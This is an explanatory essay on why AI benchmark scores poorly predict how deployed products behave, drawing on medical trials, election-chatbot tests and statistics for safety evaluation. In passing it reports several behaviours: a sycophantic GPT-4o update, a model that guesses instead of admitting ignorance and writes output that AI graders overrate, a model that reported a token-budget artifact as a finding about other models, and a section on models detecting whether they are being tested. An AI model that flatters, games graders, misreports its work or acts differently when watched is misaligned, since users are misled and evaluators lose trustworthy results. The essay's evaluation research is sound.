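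Writing on the day OpenAI published its account, the programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine, so the case is weak evidence that their impressions should usually override test results. It is stronger evidence for following up on those impressions. Asking the testers what felt off, then writing a few dozen prompts to check, might have revealed the problem before launch.

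### Models that lead on one axis and lag on another

Newer models also score very differently on tests of different qualities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard maths problems. The same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to a table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

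According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the index gives agents real freelance projects, such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good. Many of these projects have little to do with maths, and the two percentages are on different scales, so the 77-point difference between them has no meaning as a quantity. But a firm that took the maths score as a sign that GPT-6 Astra could replace its freelancers would have been badly wrong. Scores on the index are rising quickly, from 2.5% for the best agent when the index was released to 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so this gap may not last.

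*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, second overall and second in factual accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2 in both. But at maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, instead of saying that it didn't know.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In an invented example, a model with that 59% guessing rate answers 60% of a product's questions correctly. It gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40%, or about 24% of all questions. A more cautious model answers 50% correctly and gives wrong answers to 10% of the rest, or 5% of all questions. If saying "I don't know" counts as zero, the cautious model is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about 0.54 times as much harm as a right answer does good.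 Medical advice almost certainly meets that condition.

Guessing can also change independently of knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without a drop in accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra then gained 5 points on the overall index, but its reported guessing rate rose to 59%. The test may have changed slightly between the two reports. A company that upgraded because of the index could have got a model that guessed more.

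GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released at the same time, scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the overall index but 3 points lower on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Most of that drop came from a test of questions about software, where the new model left out key facts more often. The overall index would therefore have been a poor reason to upgrade a tool that explains code to programmers.

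These contrasts also appear between rival models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has a record maths score of 170 and leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks. On software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The differences are small, but a software company that chose by the combined index would pick the model with the lower software score.

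Some qualities a product needs are hard to measure. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra as mostly negative, because the model solves very hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly, which would raise its scores on AI-graded tests without making it more useful. This is one commentator's reading of scattered reactions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models nice to work with.

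### How strongly benchmarks agree

These examples may be hand-picked exceptions, since a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

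Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captured about half of the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, separated models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and maths (mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude) from models with the opposite profile. The analysis filled in missing scores from similar models, which probably made the benchmarks look somewhat more alike than they are.

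Two older studies support the same conclusion. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other.

To see what such a correlation is worth to a buyer, take two models at random and ask how often the one with the better test score is also better on the quality that the product needs. If the two qualities are jointly normal across models, with correlation c, the probability is

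P = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π.

The formula follows from a geometric argument. D is the difference between the two models on the tested quality, and E is their difference on the needed one, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Then E = cD + √(1 − c²)Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of D. The point (D, Z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. D and E have opposite signs in two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(c), out of a full turn of 2π. The models therefore rank in opposite orders on the two qualities with probability arccos(c)/π, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

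At c = 0.7, the better-scoring model is the better choice about 75% of the time, and at c = 0.9 about 86%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Reaching 95% would require a c of nearly 0.99. Epoch AI's figure of 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories is a rank correlation, which under these assumptions corresponds to a c of about 0.70. Even with a correlation this strong, two tests from different categories would rank about one pair of models in four in opposite orders.

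That calculation ignores the size of the lead. If one model leads by L standard deviations of the models' test scores, the probability becomes

P = Φ(cL / √(2(1 − c²))),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Lead on the test | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 64% | 77% |
| One standard deviation | 76% | 93% |
| Two standard deviations | 92% | 99.8% |

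If exam scores across models have a standard deviation of 8 points, A's lead over B is half a standard deviation. If the correlation between exam score and quality of advice is 0.7, A has a 64% chance of giving better advice than B.

Both formulas assume that A and B are like random draws from the population of models that produced the correlation. This is the weakest assumption for a buyer, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. Results on one of its benchmarks run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. A wide range of model sizes has a similar effect. In one of the older studies, the main ability, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count.

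Buyers usually choose among a few recent models of similar strength. If the test scores on their shortlist are only half as spread out as in the whole field, a correlation of 0.7 falls to

0.7 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.7² + 0.7² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.44,

and the better-scoring model of a random pair is the better choice only about 65% of the time. The assumption of normality can fail too. Once several models score close to 100% on a test, as on FrontierMath Tier 4, their order there is hardly informative. In the other direction, random error in the scores lowers published correlations, so the underlying abilities are probably more closely related than the figures suggest.

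Correlations also vary widely around the average. Epoch AI's combined index had a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, but the lowest was 0.46. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models in many languages, found that differences between models explained 66.7% of the variance on tests of language understanding. A model that did well on one broad set of exam questions tended to do well on another. On reasoning tests, strength in maths did not carry over reliably to common sense or to identifying what a pronoun refers to. The clinics' exam is therefore probably a decent guide to performance on other exams of medical knowledge, but a weaker guide to how well a model reasons about a patient's confused account.

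Almost all of this evidence also concerns capabilities, such as maths, coding and reasoning. It doesn't show that capability scores predict whether a model flatters users, guesses when it shouldn't or asks a patient the right follow-up question. Developers have strong reasons to improve every popular capability test at once, which could produce high correlations even if the underlying abilities were separate. Epoch AI considers this possibility and finds that the data fit either explanation. If the correlations come from developers' efforts, a quality that no popular test covers may not improve with the rest.

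Even where a high score picks out the better models, it may not show that they are good enough. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had models do tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked them by the standards for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and they were also ahead on the combined index. But they met only 65% of the requirements on average, and a task is ready to automate only when a model meets all of them. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported this as a finding about the models' abilities.

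In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the next versions and got a similar result. None of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the combined index. However, Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

The clinics could try to measure how well exam scores predict good advice, but they would need to test many models. If clinicians graded the advice of 12 models and found a correlation of 0.7 with exam scores, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9. It would take less work for the clinicians to grade only A and B, using the same realistic questions for both. They could record separately whether each reply was correct, whether the patient could follow it, whether the model guessed and whether it missed an emergency.

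## From the model alone to a product with users

Even if the clinicians graded A's and B's replies to realistic questions, they would be judging only the models. Patients will use the chosen model through a service with its own system prompt, memory and phone interface, and will then decide for themselves what to do about a cough or a chest pain.

### Why a model's score doesn't settle how a product behaves

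Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the problem as

B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M is the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), S is the scaffold, and C is the context, which includes the users, their tasks and any human oversight.

Their example is two medical services built on the same model. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first service passes the question straight to the model and returns its first answer, while the second makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Any test of the model alone gives both services the same score, so nobody can tell from that score how either service will behave. Statisticians call a quantity like B non-identifiable, because the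 same data fit several different values of it.

The argument is valid, but a model's score can still help predict a product's behaviour without determining it, just as a person's height helps predict their weight. How well it does so depends on how much the behaviour changes with the scaffold and the context, which has to be measured.

Few benchmarks measure how a model interacts with users. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders check 16 well-known benchmarks for eight properties that matter when someone uses a product, such as asking for missing information or correcting misunderstandings. None of the 16 scored whether a model helps users check its answers, for example by stating its assumptions. Only one gave even indirect credit for letting users steer how the model reaches an answer.

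Using real users' questions didn't solve this. WildBench draws its tasks from over a million real conversations but scores only one response per task. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people talk to models and vote on the answers, but it covered fewer of the eight properties than Chatbot Arena did.

Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the benchmarks themselves and took the eight properties from research on human-computer interaction, so different choices could have produced a more favorable result. They also coded strictly. One coder gave the benchmark HELM partial credit for measuring explanations, but the final score was zero because those measurements serve researchers, not users.

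### One scaffold, three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether a scaffold affects all models alike. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out something important. Two raters who didn't know which system prompt was in use scored how well each response helped the user to check it, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (substantially). These are the averages for the 12 incomplete questions:

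| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user check the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 questions and left GPT-4o's average unchanged. In the variance model, this is an interaction between model and scaffold. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, but Claude scored highest with the checking prompt, so a buyer who tested only plain chatbots would have picked the wrong model for a product that uses that prompt.

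Claude's rise is less surprising than GPT-4o's flat result, since the prompt told Claude to do what the raters were looking for. The flat result is also uncertain, because a test with 12 questions per cell could easily miss a moderate effect. In an example the paper gives outside the test, GPT-4o responds to a checking prompt with its confidence, its assumptions and ways to verify the answer, so a differently worded prompt might have worked on it. The raters scored what the models offered, so the test doesn't show whether users would check anything.

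Vishwarupe and colleagues say that evidence from a lower level, such as the model alone, gives only an upper bound for claims about a higher level, such as the deployed product. If that means a product can't do better than its model does alone, their own test contradicts it, because Claude did far better with the right scaffold. Testing a model alone may underestimate or overestimate how well the product will perform.

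### When the scaffold and context can be ignored

As with a new language or token budget, A's lead over B carries over to the product if the new scaffold and context affect both models about equally. A very large lead would remain despite most differences in how these changes affect the two models, but a lead of four points might not.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing the model inside the finished scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that, for agents, rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were far more reliable than rankings of the models themselves. Testing this way works well for the company that sorts invoices with one locked instruction, because no user intervenes between the model's output and the result.

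A public chat service can keep its scaffold constant, but not its users. Companies already watch real users through A/B tests and usage data, but these don't replace the benchmark's predictions. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether it helps users catch its mistakes. For example, OpenAI's sycophantic update looked favourable in its A/B test. Usage data also arrives only after people have started using the product, which is late for a service that advises on chest pain.

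### A randomised trial of medical advice

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues at Oxford ran a trial of people using models for medical advice. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), they worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage, and recruited 1,298 people in Britain. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual sources, such as an internet search, the National Health Service website or their own experience. Each participant had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance.

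| | Models tested alone | Participants using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. This comparison matters more to a deployment decision than the fall from 94.9%. If people without a model had identified the condition only 10% of the time, a success rate of 34% would have been a strong argument for offering a model. Mondal and Bhardwaj generalize this point by defining a system's utility as the change it makes in what a person can do.

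The second row also shows that the models chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time, even with complete information and no participants involved. Someone who looked only at how often the models named the condition would have missed this.

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three problems. Participants often didn't know what to tell the model, small differences in wording produced very different answers, and the replies mixed good and bad advice that participants struggled to tell apart. Reuters reports that one participant with the haemorrhage scenario mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. Another participant described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie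 down in a dark room.

The trial covered in 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) measured people and chatbots together, although the headline mentions only the chatbots. Non-identifiability applies here too, since a poor result for the combination doesn't show which part failed. The participants also weren't ill. Real patients know more about their own headaches than someone reading about one, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so it's hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

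### Where the 61 points went

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to break down the fall from 95% to 34%. They started with the original test and dropped one of its assumptions at a time:

| What the score measures | Correct | Points lost | Share of the previous score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
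| Model's answer to a complete prompt written by doctors | 95% | | |
| Model's answer to a single query written by a participant | 83% | 12 | 13% |
| Model's performance in a conversation of several turns | 64% | 19 | 23% |
| Participant's own conclusion | 34% | 30 | 47% |

They call the first two losses failures of task assumptions. A task assumption is that the conversations in the test resemble those in deployment. More precisely, it is that P_B = P_D, where P_B is the distribution of prompts and responses in the benchmark and P_D is the distribution in deployment. An evaluator can check this by collecting some real conversations and comparing them with those in the test.

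An outcome assumption is an assumption that the benchmark's measure of success tracks the result that matters. For example, the original test treated the model's answer as the final decision, but in the trial the participant made the decision. Conversation records can't show what someone did after closing the chat.

Better benchmarks can therefore remove only the first kind of error. A designer could replace the doctors' prompts with participants' own words and let the conversation run for several turns. The benchmark score would then be 64%, which is much closer to the truth but still 30 points too high.

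A designer might simulate patients who also make the final decision. That could work only if the simulated patients accept, ignore and misread advice about as often as real ones. The designer would need data on real people to know that, so a benchmark can't establish it by itself. Once a trial has supplied such data, a benchmark could reuse it for similar products.

#### Why the order matters

The size of each loss depends on the order in which Raman and colleagues dropped the assumptions. Suppose the models would score 80% (an invented figure) in a multi-turn conversation with someone who had all the information that doctors put in the original prompts. Introducing the conversation first would then lower the score by 15 points, and switching to participants' own words would lower it by another 16. The two effects overlap because a model that can ask follow-up questions may recover some of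 what a patient leaves out.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the two task losses always add up to 31 points. That is true when both task steps come before the outcome step, because every such order starts at 95% and ends at 64%, but it isn't true for other orders. Suppose people who saw the models' answers to the complete prompts would reach the right conclusion 70% of the time. Dropping the outcome assumption first would then lower the rate by 25 points, leaving 36 points for the task assumptions instead of 31.

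The split of the gap into two roughly equal parts also depends on subtracting percentages. As a share of the successes remaining before each step, the final loss was by far the largest, at almost half. That loss is whatever the first two steps didn't explain, so it may include causes that have little to do with how people make decisions. Raman and colleagues present the breakdown as an illustration from one trial, and it would be a mistake to apply the 31 and 30 points to another product.

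Comparing these scores helps in deciding what to fix. Teaching a model more medicine could raise the first score only slightly, because it was already 95%. Getting the model to ask better questions might recover some of the 31 points lost next, and a clearer final recommendation might recover some of the last 30.

### Newer models and real clinics

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions or give clearer advice. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how a patient would do with a model from late 2026, but it is still good evidence that a high score for a model alone doesn't guarantee a benefit to the people using it.

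Evidence on difficult conversations also comes from outside this trial. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which performance fell by an average of 39% when models moved from complete single prompts to incomplete conversations of several turns. Newer medical benchmarks are starting to include such cases. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tests models on vague descriptions of symptoms, where the best first reply may be a question. An answer that mentions weakness on one side of the body would call for emergency care, while one that mentions a skipped meal and a quick recovery might need only brief advice.

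Such conversations are harder to score than exam answers. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed the communication in some of the Oxford trial's conversations. When a model failed to respond, one rater attributed it to a technical problem and the other considered it hostile.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of a finished product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. For more than half of the emergencies, the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or family playing down the symptoms. A test of a real product can still use artificial questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026)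 attributes part of the measured failure to the evaluation's format.

#### Two clinics in Nigeria

In the first half of 2025, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested a model with real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). The model advised health workers instead of patients. At each of 660 visits, a health worker examined the patient, wrote a care plan, and wrote a revised plan after receiving the model's comments. A physician then examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

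The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians, however, saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of about 2, so a large benefit on this measure is unlikely.

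Results for laboratory testing were mixed. After receiving the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria but more for anaemia and urinary infections. They didn't find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Giving health workers the final decision therefore did little to filter out unhelpful advice.

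Independent academic physicians also read the written plans for 59 of the patients, and they were much more impressed:

| Who judged the plans for these 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians who read the notes | 63% | 15.8 points fewer |
| On-site physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | 3.6 points fewer (not significant) |

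An evaluator who relied on expert readers would have reported a clear success. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the on-site physicians may have known better which treatments would work for a particular patient, but that the more highly trained academics may have judged long-term risks better. The 59 cases weren't a random sample, and the 12-point difference is only borderline significant in a rough calculation that treats the two sets of ratings as independent. This difference is a good reason to be wary of grading medical advice from transcripts alone, but it doesn't prove that the readers were wrong.

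Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support for health workers is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries. That seems fair for the system they tested. However, nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study couldn't measure whether patients would have recovered faster. Newer models might also give better advice. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its comments improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers and the physicians.

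#### A supervised chatbot

A more recent study had a chatbot talk to patients directly. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety rules set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the 95% upper limit on the stop rate is about 3%, which would be up to about 300 stops a month for a service with 10,000 monthly conversations. The study took place at one hospital, was funded by Google's parent company, and had no comparison group. It supports further trials with a physician watching, but is weak evidence of how the chatbot would do unsupervised.

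For the clinics, the most useful next test would be a small pilot of the whole service in each language, with clinicians reading every conversation before patients act on it. The clinics would need to compare the service with what patients do now, such as calling a nurse, and find out what patients did after using it. Raman and colleagues recommend working towards such a trial in stages, since checking a few dozen real conversations first is much cheaper.

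### Code that passes tests

Raman and colleagues contrast healthcare with programming, where they think evaluations are representative because a computer can run the code in isolation. This is right when a task only requires correct output, but it overstates how representative evaluations are of most software work, where a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a change into the shared code.

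Automated tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. A maintainer may reject working code because it duplicates an existing function, breaks the project's conventions or will be hard to change later. This gap resembles the one in the medical trial. Adding a security check to a benchmark makes the test more like the job, but only the maintainers can say whether they would accept the code.

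A count of merged changes is also an incomplete measure of the outcome. It wouldn't reveal the loss of skills among junior engineers that the hypothetical company in Mondal and Bhardwaj overlooked. To detect that loss, the company would have to check how the engineers perform later without the assistant.

### The same model through different interfaces

Evaluators often send their questions through a developer interface, which lets software query a model directly and may leave out parts of the consumer product. This caused a dispute just before the US midterm elections in November 2026, after the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the October results, in which 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated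 and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the web. If so, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. But Anthropic's objection would be reasonable against any test that judged a consumer product using only the developer interface.

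The clinics would probably build their chat service on a developer interface, so they couldn't count on safeguards that exist only in the company's own app. A test of the app might therefore make the model look safer than it would be in their service.

The same product can give different users different answers. CyberScoop describes a test in which States United put election questions to the free version of ChatGPT and to Google's AI search tool, collecting nearly a thousand responses in six states. For Google, the testers compared private browsing with accounts that had a history of visiting election-sceptical websites. States United concluded in *Intelligence Gaps* that users' account histories may shape the answers. An evaluator who always starts with a clean account would miss any such effect.

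Products that use several agents add another source of variation, because each agent responds partly to what the others write. A safety test of one agent working alone can't show whether agents in a team would check each other's work or each leave the checking to another.

### Models can represent whether they are being tested

A model's internal activity can also reflect whether a prompt comes from a test or from deployment. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, the detector correctly identified which was which about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across four sets of prompts designed to test for deception, the share it classified as tests ranged from 37% to 100%. This doesn't show that the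 model behaved differently as a result, but it means that evaluators can't simply assume a model will behave the same way with real users.

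## When one evaluation is enough to act on

No set of tests will cover every difference between an exam and a chat service, so at some point the clinics have to act on incomplete evidence. Whether another test is worth running depends on how likely the current evidence is to lead them to the wrong decision, how much harm that decision would do before someone reversed it, and how much money and time the test would take.

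### Why a failure can settle more than a pass

Suppose clinicians put 300 realistic questions to A, and in one reply A tells a patient with crushing chest pain to lie down and rest. If the clinics won't launch a service that does this, they can decide against A on this evaluation alone, whatever it scored on the exam. They should first check that the failure is real, because a good model can fail a faulty test, for example one with a token budget that cuts off answers.

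Suppose all 300 replies were safe. The clinics would know that A answered those questions safely in that language and with that system prompt, but they would know little about how it handles other questions, languages or prompts. Even on questions like these, A could still sometimes give dangerous advice, though the result shows that it doesn't do so very often.

The asymmetry is weaker for common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at some elevated rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. The table, derived from Kaur's figures for a test with 520 prompts, shows how far each result shifts the odds between the two hypotheses.

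| Elevated rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 times towards the lower rate | 7 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the elevated rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.9 times towards the elevated rate |

Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when harm is common. That is true at a failure rate of 1%, but a model with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean result and a single failure both suggest a lower rate. The comparison doesn't show that a clean test can offset a serious failure. One failure is decisive when the decision-maker can't accept even one, as with the chest pain, or when an acceptable model would almost never fail.

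### The rule of three

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound is about 1%, or up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

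| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 100 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound only to about 1.6%, but it also creates a lower bound of about 0.017%, or 170 failures in a million uses. If each failure is a missed heart attack, that lower bound may be enough for the clinics to act on.

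Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials that report no harm, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a clean test of a chat service. If the grader can't recognise dangerous advice in Swahili, 300 clean trials in Swahili are not evidence that the service's advice is safe.

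The trials must also be independent. As with the GSM-Symbolic variants, prompts written from the same template are not. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, n prompts carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the 300 questions came from 12 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ were 0.1, they would count as about 88. The upper bound would rise from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, and also warns against counting every message from a human tester as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

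Above all, the test prompts must resemble the prompts the model will receive in deployment. Finding no failures in one population of prompts puts no upper limit on failures in another unless something links the two. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference is partly deliberate, because the tests imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, so nobody can say how accurate the imitation is.

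### Getting more from the same trials

A model may answer a prompt safely one time and dangerously the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of responses to repeated prompts, even at temperature 0. Running each prompt only once can therefore miss prompts that fail occasionally.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. The result depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper calculates it first for harmful output only, then adds responses that should have been refusals, and then adds gibberish.

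Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go further and forecast failures that a test is too small to reveal. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, even when none of the sampled responses did. They then convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the ten highest-scoring queries, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so extending the line predicts the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

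Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean pass mark would have given no forecast. The method assumes that later queries come from the same population as the test queries. Real attackers would adapt to the model's replies, but the simulated attackers in the study didn't.

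### Choosing between two models

Suppose the clinics have no idea beforehand whether A or B is better, and the better model scores higher on their test 75% of the time, which is about what a correlation of 0.7 between test scores and performance on what the clinics need would give. If A scores higher, the probability that A is better is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1.

A second test with the same accuracy also favours A. If its errors are independent of the first test's, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, and the probability rises to 90%. If the tests share a blind spot, it rises less. For two tests of accuracy a whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that they are right when they agree is

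P = (a² + ρa(1 − a)) / (a² + (1 − a)² + 2ρa(1 − a)).

| Correlation between errors | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 77% |
| 1 | 75% |

A second English medical exam would probably be near the bottom of this table, because both exams reward guessing and neither involves a confused patient. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also passed its A/B test partly because of a shared blind spot. Having clinicians grade replies to Thai and Swahili patients would add more, because their grades and the exam scores could be misleading for mostly different reasons.

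Adding a second, independent test that is also 75% accurate doesn't by itself make the clinics more likely to choose correctly. The two tests agree 62.5% of the time, and the choice is then right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the clinics can only guess, and they are right half the time. Overall they choose correctly 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 50% = 75% of the time, the same as with one test. The second result helps them judge how confident to be, but it improves the decision only if they respond to a disagreement by doing something else, such as keeping their nurses' phone line or running a third test. Following the majority of three independent tests would be right 84% of the time. Following one test with 90% accuracy would be better still, so the money is often better spent on a more realistic test than on more tests of the same kind.

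### Whether another test is worth its cost

Let q₁ be the probability of choosing correctly now, q₂ the probability after a better test, and L the loss from a wrong choice before the clinics reverse it. The better test is worth running if

cost of the test + cost of the delay < (q₂ − q₁) × L.

In an invented example, the worse model would cost the clinics an extra $2,000 a month in nurses' time, and a test would raise their chance of choosing correctly from 75% to 90%. Under a two-year contract with no exit, the loss from a wrong choice, L, is $48,000, so the test is worth up to $7,200. If the clinics could notice the mistake and switch after two months, L would be $4,000 and the test would be worth up to $600.

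Delaying the service to run a test also costs money. If the service would save $5,000 a month and the test takes a month, the clinics should pay no more than $2,200 for the test, even under the two-year contract. If they can exit easily, they should skip the test and start the service.

This arithmetic works for nurses' time but badly for a missed emergency, because cancelling the contract doesn't undo the harm to the patient. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't reverse that decision either, whatever it learns afterwards.

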